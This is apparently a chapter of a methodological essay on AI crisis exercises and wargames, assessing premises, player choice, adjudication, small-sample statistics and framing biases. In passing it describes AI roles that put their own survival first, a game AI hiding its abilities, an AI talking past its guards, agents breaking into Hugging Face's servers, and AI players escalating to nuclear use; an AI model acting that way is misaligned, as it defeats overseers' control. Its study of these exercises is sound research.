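The most important choice was the cause of the attack. The designers wanted a scenario that would be useful for AI-enabled cyberattacks by states as well as for attacks by AI acting alone, and they "chose to lean into the risk of the loss of control". One reason they gave was that a rogue AI would act through computer networks, at least at first, so preparations for the two dangers overlap. The other was that, although nobody knows how a loss of control would come about, people often describe its potential scale as very large. These are sensible reasons to rehearse a loss of control, but they do not make one likely. An exercise that assumes a loss of control cannot show whether one is likely, even if an hour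 spent imagining it leaves some players more worried.

The time horizon also affects the results, though less obviously. RAND sets these exercises 12 to 18 months ahead, because AI is improving quickly and the researchers wanted to see what a crisis might look like soon. (In their summary of this scenario, the attack comes even earlier, in late 2025 or early 2026.) Players must assume that politics, technology and known weaknesses are about the same as today, except where the scenario changes them. The AI has therefore become far more dangerous while the defences have not improved. That may be realistic over a year, but a designer who sets the same attack ten years ahead should let banks, power companies and regulators adapt too, and the players might then find fewer gaps.

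### Who played and who paid

Smith and colleagues report who filled the places in each run. The totals are added here.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
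| All | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places and analysts filled 33. Eleven of the 17 officials were in the fourth run, which had no analysts. In the other three runs, only 6 of 39 players had been in government, and nine of the twelve people in the third run were junior analysts. The report's statements about what participants "in all exercises" wanted therefore mostly describe the views of people who study AI and security professionally.

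RAND wanted a broad mix of participants because, with so much uncertain, people with different experience might notice different problems. That is reasonable for an exploratory exercise. Comparing the conclusions of the officials in the fourth run with those of the analysts would have been useful, but the report mostly pools the runs. The comparison would have been imperfect anyway, because the team made small changes to the scenario and options between runs to sharpen the discussion.

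RAND started the project itself and paid for it from its operating income and gifts. The donors it names include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom have supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that its donors and grantors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations", and nothing in the report suggests otherwise. But the statement does not cover the choice of subject. Even donors who never see a draft can affect which scenarios exist by paying for a centre that studies AGI rather than, say, AI and wages.

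### Other premises for AI exercises

Every exercise needs a premise. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes an expert workshop on governing complex AI systems in which each session had a story, roles and stated constraints. It reports that the detailed assumptions helped to cut unproductive "what if" debates and that the format encouraged more specific and usable results. However, some of those "what ifs" may have been good objections to the premise.

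Many AI exercises assume a race between the United States and China. In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, an American company says it has reached AGI and asks Washington for support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players responded to this premise in different ways over six runs. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to slow China down or speed up American work, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. But both groups were responding to a question about China that the designers had chosen.

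The premise that China is racing to superintelligence is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". It adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, so exercises that repeat it could do some harm. A game's incentives can also produce a race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on the Intelligence Rising games, links racing to the enormous money, power and control that advanced AI might bring, and found direct competition between states in a large minority of games. A designer who made the prize smaller, or easier to share, would probably see less racing.

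The speed of progress also matters. In Two Moonshots, the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Gradual change is harder to put into a crisis exercise, and scenario planning suits it better. If hospitals hand over drug ordering to AI one ward at a time until nobody remembers how to do it by hand, no single event would prompt officials to meet.

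Players set different priorities when the scenario is built on misuse. In RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of the scenario with 119 participants, whose highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. That priority makes sense in a pandemic, as a shutdown switch does when robots are killing people, but neither result helps a government with one budget choose between the two.

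Designers also decide who counts as an actor. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had public backing from the players' own government. The officials therefore had to discuss the embarrassment and cost of acting against a company the state had promoted, an issue that hardly arises when the culprit is an anonymous swarm of AI agents. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

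Players in Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and the European exercises all wanted governments to be able to assess AI systems without depending entirely on the companies that make them. The exercises had different premises, which makes it less likely that any single premise produced this request. However, they are far from independent tests, because they shared a parent organisation, a two-turn crisis and players in government roles. RAND plans to compare results across its scenarios and should have plenty of material, since Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in roughly the first year and RAND now puts the total in the hundreds.

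### Experiments on scenarios and bias

A framing effect is a change in people's judgement caused by how a situation is presented rather than by its facts. Researchers have tested, mostly in business settings, whether scenarios reduce or increase such biases, with mixed results.

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports the most encouraging result. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced the framing effect and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. The evidence on decision quality is limited because the students rated their own decisions.

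Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied people much more like the users of a government exercise. They ran three one-day workshops at American transport agencies, where executives and planners assessed real proposals for roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Each expert first gave general recommendations for or against the proposals, without a scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to one of three or four futures, balancing the groups by type of employer. Each group worked only on its own future in the morning, and everyone saw all the futures in the afternoon. The experts gave their general recommendations again at the end of the day, and in two workshops also after the morning session.

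After the morning session at a seaport, experts had changed 71 per cent of their individual judgements about investments, and the changes tended to match what their group had found in its scenario. When a group had found an investment useful, 63 per cent of the changed judgements about it became more favourable, compared with 47 per cent of changed judgements overall. When a group had found an investment wasteful, 69 per cent became less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. The experts were still being asked about the real next 30 years, so one imagined future had influenced their advice about the real one. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37 per cent of their judgements.

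There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The study had no control group that spent the day without scenarios, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. The researchers also judged which investments were useful in a future by the votes of the same experts whose opinions they were measuring. If a persuasive colleague talked a group into liking a rail line, the line's measured usefulness and the experts' opinion of it would both rise, whatever the scenario. I still think the result is a warning for an exercise like Robot Insurgency, in which every player sees one future.

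The port experts' average confidence was almost the same after they had seen all the futures (0.814) as before the workshop (0.811), although most individual judgements had changed. Of two earlier studies with students, one found lower confidence after scenarios and the other found higher. Recommendations did change usefully in the third workshop, which involved 27 experts at a federal agency. The share that favoured committing to specific projects, the least flexible way of investing, fell from 65 to 50 per cent.

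Contrasting scenarios can also make judgement worse. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) asked 68 business students to forecast next week's demand for six products from charts of the previous 20 weeks. One group saw only the charts. Two other groups also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, written in mild language for one group and strong language for the other. The researchers had generated the demand figures at random around 125 units, so 125 was the best forecast. Students without scenarios were off from 125 by an average of 16.9 units, compared with 24.3 for those who read mild scenarios and 23.4 for those who read strong ones.

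The students seem to have relied on the scenario that matched the latest demand figure and discounted the other, favoring the optimistic one when demand had just risen. The scenarios also did not correct their overconfidence, since nearly all the students in every group underestimated how much demand would vary. Yet those who had read scenarios rated them above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting, which is a good reason not to judge an exercise by its participants' ratings.

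Demand in the experiment was random, so the scenarios contained no real information and any attention to them could only hurt. A good AI scenario might teach an official something true. But officials could easily have the same habit of picking the story that fits the latest news. Those who play Robot Insurgency a week after a real cyberattack may find it more convincing than they would have a month earlier.

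These results may be compatible. Working through scenarios could make people less attached to the original description of a problem but attach them to a new one. *Overcoming strategic persistence* is consistent with the first effect. In a business simulation where players had to change strategy to succeed, imagining several futures helped them switch by building belief in a new strategy, although the effect depended on how well they had done before. None of these experiments tested a crisis exercise or a question about AI, so a designer can use them to identify likely problems but not to estimate how large those problems will be.

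### Testing the usual remedies

The standard advice is to use contrasting scenarios. RAND has published eight AGI futures, including ones in which the United States leads, its rivals gain power, or the world halts development after a large AI malfunction. A set like this at least shows that the designers considered more than one outcome. Whether it corrects readers' judgement depends on how they use it. Goodwin's students had two opposing stories side by side and mostly ignored one. In two further experiments, reported in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues found that seeing an opposing scenario changes how people judge the first one, even though each describes a separate possible world.

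It is probably better to have a separate team consider each future and write down its advice before everyone meets. The transport workshops worked roughly this way and ended with more flexible choices. Goodwin and his co-authors also suggest separate groups, but they did not test the idea. The final discussion needs care too, because participants drift towards the worst case. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes a day of scenario work in spring 2025 with officials from the Privy Council Office, academics and business people. It recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios.

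A version in which little goes wrong would be more revealing, and I know of no AI exercise that has published one alongside its crisis version. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, players might learn that a faulty software update caused the deaths, that engineers have withdrawn it, and that no agents are spreading. RAND could have given this version to two of its four groups, ideally chosen at random. If those players had asked for the same capabilities, the format or their existing beliefs would probably explain the requests. If they had regretted shutting down half the country's vehicles, the report would have included a drawback of the shutdown that the existing script makes easy to forget. Four groups are too few for firm conclusions, but RAND has since run enough sessions to test this properly.

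The quiet version of the scenario has to be fair, so someone who expects things to go reasonably well should write it. Shell's three-miracle scenario would make a poor control because Shell wrote it to discredit business as usual.

Critics are also most useful before play. Two RAND colleagues reviewed the Robot Insurgency report, but reviewers of a finished report can't find out what players would have done with an option they never saw, though they can correct overstated conclusions. For the Calder exercise, the ministry could show the draft to an engineer who thinks the agent's behaviour is implausible, a pharmacist the shutdown would affect, and an official who opposes new powers. Each could write down what they expect the players to conclude, and the organisers could keep the predictions sealed until after the exercise. If the critics can predict most of the findings from the script alone,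 the ministry will have learned little by running the exercise.

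## Choosing the players and judging their moves

The Calder findings also depend on who attends and how the umpire rules, which a critic cannot know from the script. If the minister sends a deputy who has no power to order a shutdown, the organisers may record that the government lacks this power, even though the minister has it. If the umpire believes that Calder's engineers could repair the agent within an hour, the crisis ends early, and the players conclude that hospitals can manage without a paper backup.

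### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising is probably the best-documented game about the future of AI. It grew out of the early role-plays that Avin and colleagues described. Players now form four teams. Two play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Baidu or Tencent.

Each turn, a team divides its research effort among AI technologies and chooses two "policy actions", which can be anything the players think of, such as an export ban or a treaty offer. The limit of two forces teams to prioritize. All teams make their choices before learning what the others chose, and the facilitator then works out the results of all the choices together.

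Research follows a technology tree, a chart drawn up before the game that shows which discoveries and products depend on which earlier ones. Players find out what is on it by spending research effort. Each team also has scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget. Actions raise or lower these scores, and the facilitator uses them to decide how later actions turn out, so a government with a lot of cyber power should have a better chance of stealing a company's research.

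*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* calls Intelligence Rising a tabletop exercise designed mainly for teaching. By the definitions above, it is a wargame, because players' actions change the situations they face next. Much of the work began at CSER, a Cambridge research centre, whose *Intelligence Rising* page lists five versions for different audiences, including an online role-play and an educational board game.

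The study draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play. Its facilitators say that international agreements often emerged and then came under strain, that cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and that unexpected crises could change a game's direction. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports two more of their observations: companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally, and governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI.

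These patterns come from the recollections of the game's three senior facilitators. An elicitation specialist, whose job is to draw out experts' judgements in a structured way, questioned them about what they had seen over four years. People remember dramatic endings, such as a missile strike, better than uneventful ones, such as the forming of a committee, so "often" and "sometimes" could be some way off the true counts. The facilitators had also ruled on the players' moves, so their beliefs about AI helped produce the patterns they later recalled. Three of the study's four authors had helped develop the game, and one of the game's stated purposes is to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI.

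The study presents its findings as lessons from facilitators, and they are useful as such. Regulators would do well to look for the gap between what companies tell governments and what they do internally. The finding that companies race is less informative, because the game is set in conditions that already resemble a race. To learn how often these behaviors occur, someone who had not run the games would have to count them in turn-by-turn records.

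### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Its exercise leaves much more to the facilitator. Ω Labs' *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an invitation to a session at a community space, lists roles for the American government, the leadership and the safety team of a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months, so a session of three to four hours can cover at most eight turns, or two years of events.

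The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain. The invitation doesn't mention a technology tree or power scores, so the facilitator decides whether an outcome is uncertain and how uncertain it is.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes an afternoon he spent playing the AI. A dozen people took part, including a president, a chief of staff and a man who played the entire AI safety community. A dice roll determined the values of Adler's character. The AI was not evil, but Adler was meant to put its survival ahead of what was right for humanity if the two conflicted.

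Having a person play the AI can raise possibilities that a scripted AI would not. Participants report that in one game, a group of AIs with bad intentions refused to build more powerful successors because they doubted that they could control them. In another, a well-meaning AI announced that it was holding back its abilities whenever the Western players tried to draw them out. Its alarmed allies assumed that it was hostile, and its player explained only after the game that the aim had been a smooth transition. Both ideas are worth researching, but people came up with them, and nobody can think of what a much more intelligent system would do. Reality also has to decide whether an AI player's moves succeed, such as an attempt to talk its way past its guards.

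Outsiders learn about these sessions largely from participants' posts, and people write about the games they found interesting, so the posts are a poor guide to how such games usually end. Intelligence Rising at least has a study of dozens of its games from a fixed period.

### How the players affect the result

Senior officials are hard to recruit for wargames. *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn't Ready*, by the American AI policy group ARI, opens with a Pentagon wargame to which four-star generals and undersecretaries were invited, but substitutes filled the seats. The scene is illustrative and gives no attendance figures, but ARI also says that the officials who would authorise complex operations rarely take part in games about them. Current and former officials filled about a third of the places in RAND's Robot Insurgency, either because RAND had similar difficulty or because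 it chose a different mix of players.

A substitute can be the better player for some questions. The deputy who runs the ministry's duty rota knows better than the minister whether anybody has a weekend number for Calder. But if the sponsor wants to know whether the minister would accept the blame for cutting off drug orders to forty hospitals, the deputy can only guess. She may be bolder than the minister because she won't have to defend the decision in parliament, or more timid if she thinks the minister will read the notes. The after-action report should record who was invited to each seat, who came, and whether that person has the authority to make the decision in real life.

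Games about an AI race nearly always need someone to play China, and in Washington or London that person is rarely a Chinese official. The China team therefore acts on what Americans or Britons believe about China. If the team chooses to race, the organisers have learned that the participants expect China to race. That is useful to know, but it is easily misreported as a finding about how Beijing would act.

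The instructions given to a team matter as much as its nationality. One participant in the AI Futures exercises played two versions with different briefings. In the first, the organisers made the American government more worried about AI, and more competent, than they expect it to be. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, the organisers gave China those traits instead, and the AIs won easily. The participant attributed this to China having less leverage than the United States. Two games cannot establish that, particularly since the facilitator's view of China's leverage would have affected how its moves turned out.

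A specialist on China would help, although specialists disagree and the good ones are busy. Organisers could also run the game with two China teams whose members hold different views, but this would take everyone another day. Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, tried a third approach, evaluating an AI system in the role of Russia during a NATO crisis in the Arctic. An AI can at least play the same opponent repeatedly. But it learned about Russia from what people have written, so it may repeat the assumptions the organisers wanted to escape.

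Volunteers also bring bias. Ω Labs recommends *AI 2027* itself as background reading, so players may well arrive knowing the plot. People who volunteer an afternoon probably already take the danger seriously. If these players race ahead and lose control of the AI, they may have shown how a race goes wrong or only acted out a plot they had read. Organisers can ask players in advance what they expect to happen and reserve a few seats for people who find the scenario far-fetched. Sceptics are harder to recruit, though, and may spend the first hour arguing with the premise.

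Even well-chosen players tend to do too much. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, point out that games give players a strong bias towards action that real life does not. A real minister can wait for more information, but a player given half an hour and two actions will usually use them, so any finding that a crisis escalated quickly calls for caution.

### When the umpire's beliefs become facts

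The facilitator's most important belief in these games is about how fast AI will progress. Suppose one facilitator thinks AI capability, on some agreed measure, doubles every six months, and another thinks it doubles every year. After three years of game time, the first facilitator's players have an AI 64 times as capable as the one they started with, and the second's have one 8 times as capable. Treaties and inspections that would work in the second game may come too late in the first. Players treat the facilitator's assumption as a fact about the world and draw lessons from it.

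Adler's game was openly about what would happen if AI advanced as fast as it does in *AI 2027*. That is a legitimate question, but the game is not evidence that AI will advance that fast, just as Robot Insurgency is not evidence that people will lose control of AI. Intelligence Rising builds similar assumptions into its technology tree, where critics could at least look for them.

Rules that add accidents have the same effect. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had AI models play opposing leaders in nuclear crises, under a rule that could make a player's move more violent than the one it had chosen. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that such an accident happened in 86 per cent of the matches. The amount of escalation in the matches is therefore partly a result of the rule, and it is uncertain how often real crises go wrong in this way.

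In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much adjudication can affect a game's results. The games came from an exercise by the Long Game Project, with which Epstein is affiliated. The exercise is about a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Players say what they want to do, estimate their chance of success and list reasons for and against. An adjudicator turns this into a target number, and a roll of a twenty-sided die decides whether the action succeeds. Epstein took 378 actions from nine games, kept the die rolls the same, and changed only the adjudicator.

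In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance of success and the die showed 10. The exercise's rulebook set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was free to use its own judgement, it set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

Epstein also had two AI judges go through all the actions again, to see how often each disagreed with itself.

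| Method | Who sets the odds | Outcomes that changed when the same AI judged again |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | The rulebook | None, because a rule gives the same answer twice |
| Semi-rigid | An AI that starts from the rulebook's number | 2.9% (Opus 5), 6.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Free | An AI on its own | 15.9% (Opus 5), 13.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Replacing one AI with the other added only about 3 percentage points to this, and nine games are too few to be confident of even that difference. For these judges, the choice of method mattered more than the choice of judge, so organisers may gain more from specifying how an umpire should judge than from spending weeks choosing the umpire.

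A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but successes rose only from 271 to 279 because the reversals went in both directions. Someone who checked from the totals whether the panel was too generous would have found almost nothing wrong, even though different players had won. Such reversals matter when a conclusion depends on a few events. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and most of the AI adjudicators changed how often that finding appeared.

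Epstein measured how much rulings vary and did not try to show which were right. The judges were also AIs, and human umpires may be more or less consistent. Humans would be difficult to test in the same way because they would remember their first answers. The players also followed a script. In a live game, a reversed ruling changes what everyone does next, so the effect on a whole game could be much larger than one outcome in seven.

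### What better adjudication costs

Publishing the rules lets critics check them before anyone plays, but it does not make them neutral. The players in Epstein's material claimed an average chance of success of 58.5 per cent, but the rulebook gave them 74.3 per cent, mainly because it adds as many as three points, each worth five percentage points on a twenty-sided die, for listing more reasons in favour than against. Live players would soon notice this and list more reasons in favour.

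Rules also take time. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, reports that the college's earlier games about China had strict rules and laborious adjudication, with mixed results. Players and teachers can focus on the rules and lose sight of the subject. Some of the college's seminars have since switched to a simpler exercise in which AI speeds up the rulings. A ministry with one morning for Calder could publish rules for the two or three most important questions, such as how long a repair takes, and leave the rest to judgement.

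Rolling dice with stated odds takes fewer resources. Before rolling, the umpire says, "I give the repair a 30 per cent chance," and writes it down, so anyone who disagrees can challenge a specific number. The drawback is that if the repair works by luck, the players spend the rest of the day in a future that the umpire thought unlikely, and they may learn the wrong lessons. The report on the exercise should therefore give the odds along with the result, and the last discussion should spend some time on what would have happened if the roll had gone the other way.

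A second adjudicator can show how much those odds depend on who estimates them. The wargame designer Tom Mouat has everyone estimate the odds separately and reveal them at the same time, so that nobody copies the most senior person. The group uses the median and records the spread. If one umpire gives Calder's repair a 30 per cent chance and the other gives it 80, the ministry learns that experts disagree about whether such agents can be repaired at all, which may be more useful than anything the players do next.

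A second adjudicator takes up another expert's day and adds a few minutes to each ruling. Agreement between the two is also weaker evidence than it looks, because colleagues from the same institute may share the same mistake. When the four AIs on Epstein's panel estimated odds, the spread of their answers did not show which rulings were fragile. It makes sense to use a second adjudicator only for rulings that a conclusion will depend on, and to state in the report how many rulings had one. Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a working group on the validity of wargames, would go further and analyse the adjudicators' behaviour in the same way as the players'.

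Replaying the game with other players and another umpire is the most convincing check, but it requires by far the most resources. A few replays provide only limited evidence, because an outcome that would occur in 30 per cent of games has a 24 per cent chance of not appearing in any of four. It took almost four years to run 43 games of Intelligence Rising, and a large multi-day wargame can take a year to plan. Each replay also needs new players, because returning players already know any surprises in the scenario, and there are few senior officials, such as undersecretaries, to recruit.

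### Language models as players and umpires

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can replay a game many times. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, built software in which models can write the scenario, play the roles and adjudicate. In one test, the software used an ordinary graphics card to finish a tabletop exercise about an AI incident in under a minute. The same exercise takes a small group of people twenty minutes or more. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes an archive of 3,615 game files about a dispute over Greenland, about 84 times the number of games in the Intelligence Rising study. Its main tests used only the English games because of problems with those in Danish and Chinese.

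Supporters of using AI models as players want to treat wargames more like experiments. League and Dawson argue that human players differ in background and mood, and that even a generous budget could not pay for enough games to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of what is being tested. With models, a designer can change one feature, run the game hundreds of times and compare the results. Hogan and Brennen did this on a small scale with two invented countries that both wanted the same province. They told each leader either to avoid war no matter what or to pursue the national goal even if it meant starting a war. War broke out in 1 of 20 games between two peaceful leaders, in 4 of 20 when one leader was warlike, and in 14 of 20 when both were. The difference between 1 and 4 could easily be chance. The rise to 14 is too large for that, but it is unsurprising because both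 leaders had permission to start a war.

League and Dawson got a less predictable result in their own game about two nuclear powers. The AI players avoided war when they set their own aims, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when the designers gave that side an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's matches. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame such behaviour on the models' training text, which contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson suspect that the objectives set in the games cause it. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in other ways too, so the disagreement is unresolved. Running more games to settle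 it would be inexpensive, which is a fair argument for League and Dawson's approach.

Studies that directly compare language models with people have reached different conclusions about whether these findings apply to people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) put 214 national security experts and several language models through the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. When the models simulated a team's discussion, the members agreed with one another far too easily. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

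Jaffer and Jones (2024), in *Artificial Instinct*, found the opposite tendency. They gave a committee of people and an unmodified GPT-4 the same crisis in the Taiwan Strait, which begins when an American destroyer breaks down and Chinese ships cut it off. The people escalated, while GPT-4 played defensively. This was a single comparison, so another group of people might have been more cautious than GPT-4. All the models in both studies are long out of date. Organisers who use AI players therefore have no reliable way to correct for their supposed aggression.

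The players' personalities made no difference in Lamparth's game but a large difference in Hogan and Brennen's. These results are compatible if models respond more to instructions about what to achieve than to descriptions of character, as they did in League and Dawson's game. The sentence stating an AI player's goal therefore deserves as much scrutiny from designers as the scenario.

More runs do not remove an error that every run shares. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording the prompt for a crisis, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. Repeating a game deals with the variation between runs, but a thousand games with one wording still only show how the models respond to that wording. Models have also made mistakes as umpires. In Hogan and Brennen's software, they most often repeated the same events from turn to turn and invented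 plans that no player had made. In the Calder exercise, for example, a model might have the ministry order a shutdown that no player asked for.

Replays with AI players are most useful before the human players arrive. The designers of the Calder exercise could run their draft fifty times with AI players, then reword it and run it fifty more times. If the agent is shut down in the first hour of nearly every game, the afternoon's injects will need rewriting. If the ending depends mainly on the umpire's view of the repair, two people should make that ruling. The ministry would still have to bring in its own officials to find out what they would do.

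## What results can show when organisers say they are not predictions

Suppose the ministry has played the Calder exercise four times with its own officials, and they never switched the agent off within the first hour. The organisers will probably write in the after-action report that the exercise is not a prediction. That is true, but readers must still work out what the organisers are claiming, and they are usually making several different kinds of claim.

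### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Calder example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This could happen | An AI agent could use passwords that nobody gave it | A workable mechanism, or a similar real incident |
| If this happened, people would do that | Officials would leave the agent running for the first hour | Players with the real officials' powers and pressures, and a comparison with real emergencies |
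| Players did this in so many of so many games | Officials left the agent running in four games out of four | Notes on every game, and a counting rule chosen before play |
| This will probably happen | A hospital agent will probably do this before 2029 | The rate of similar incidents so far, reasons to expect more or fewer, and a forecaster with a track record |

When organisers write "not a prediction", they withdraw only the claim that something will probably happen. They still need evidence for their other claims, some of which are easy to support. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, so organisers don't need a game to show that an agent can get into systems it was never meant to enter. Counting how often something happened in the games takes little more than careful notes.

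A claim about what people would do is much harder to support than a description of what players did, and organisers often make one without noticing. "Officials hesitated in all four games" describes a few dozen people on four mornings, but "officials would hesitate" is a prediction about people facing real patients and real lawyers, even if it is conditional on something else happening first. As League and Dawson pointed out, games push players towards action, so if the Calder players hesitated anyway, real officials would probably hesitate at least as long. If the players had shut the agent down in ten minutes, the ministry would have learned much less about a real incident, because the game itself might have made them act quickly.

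### What a handful of games can show

Four games are very few for any claim about what usually happens. If an outcome occurs in a share p of games, and the games are independent of one another, the probability that it never occurs in n games is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5 per cent gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with never seeing the outcome:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For four games, the bound is about 53 per cent, so officials might shut the agent down within the hour in about half of all such games, even though the ministry has never seen them do it. After 26 games without a quick shutdown, the bound falls to about 11 per cent, and after 43, the number in the Intelligence Rising study, to about 7 per cent. With more than about 20 games, dividing three by the number of games gives nearly the same answer.

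Unanimous results have the same weakness. Players in all four of RAND's Robot Insurgency runs tried to work out who had attacked, but the true share of runs in which players would do this could be as low as 47 per cent. Players disagreed about what to tell the public in two of the four runs. The usual 95 per cent range for that result is about 7 to 93 per cent, so it shows only that players disagree about this sometimes but not always.

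The real uncertainty is larger because games in a series are rarely independent. Suppose two facilitators each ran 13 of the 26 games. If a facilitator's beliefs completely determined the outcome, the 26 games would count as only two independent games, and the bound would rise from 11 to 78 per cent. For less extreme cases, survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent games by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of games per facilitator and r is the correlation between games with the same facilitator. With a correlation of 0.3, the 26 games count as fewer than six independent ones, and the bound is about 41 per cent.

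Players who work in the same building and have read the same papers cause a similar problem. A shared scenario is worse because all 26 games use it, so comparing them can't show how much it affected the results. A sponsor who can pay for eight more games will usually learn more from two new scripts and a new facilitator than from eight repeats.

Even a precise figure would only measure how often something happened in the games. Payne's AI players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of their matches, but that does not mean the next real crisis has a 95 per cent chance of nuclear use.

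### Why detailed stories persuade

Readers tend to remember the story better than the counts. In a full version of the Calder story, the agent finds a stored password, uses it, switches off part of its log, escapes notice for a week and leaves a hospital short of a drug. If each step has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, although each step is likely. Adding more detail, such as which drug runs out, can only lower the probability.

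Detail often makes a story seem more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) used the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. *Conjunction Fallacy* describes one of their tests, on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. *Burdensome Details* reports that the second group gave systematically higher probabilities, even though both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

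Reading about Poland may have reminded the analysts of a plausible cause that the other group had not thought of, which would be a failure of imagination by the other group more than a failure of logic. But Tversky and Kahneman also found the error when the same people judged both possibilities. In another experiment, people could win $25 if a sequence of die rolls they had chosen came up. Many chose the longer of two sequences, although the shorter one would come up whenever the longer one did. The error shrinks when people count cases instead of giving probabilities, so a facilitator might do better to ask "In how many hospitals out of a hundred?" than "How likely is it?"

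Spelling out the ways something could happen also makes it seem more likely. According to support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, this happens because people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades testing political experts' forecasts, had some of them work through scenarios of Canada breaking up. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's account on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise, but the average expert's total afterwards was 158 per cent. If all the probabilities were inflated in the same proportion, an outcome that should have been given 20 per cent was given about 32 per cent.

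Writing several contrasting scenarios may not correct for a one-sided one, because officials who study four futures may end up overestimating the likelihood of all four. Organisers can at least catch this error by asking each player for a probability for every outcome, including "none of these", and requiring the total to be 100%.

Simply imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the American election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and they then thought that candidate more likely to win. Newer evidence is less consistent. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a randomised test of personalised climate stories, with 1,654 people in the main analysis. Readers of the stories felt worse about a future without climate action than a control group did, but they did not think it significantly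 more likely. They rated the good future as less likely, however, by 0.42 points in one version and 0.30 in the other. If AI scenarios work in the same way, a grim one might make officials think good outcomes less likely without making them think disaster more likely.

### Whether a disclaimer undoes the effect

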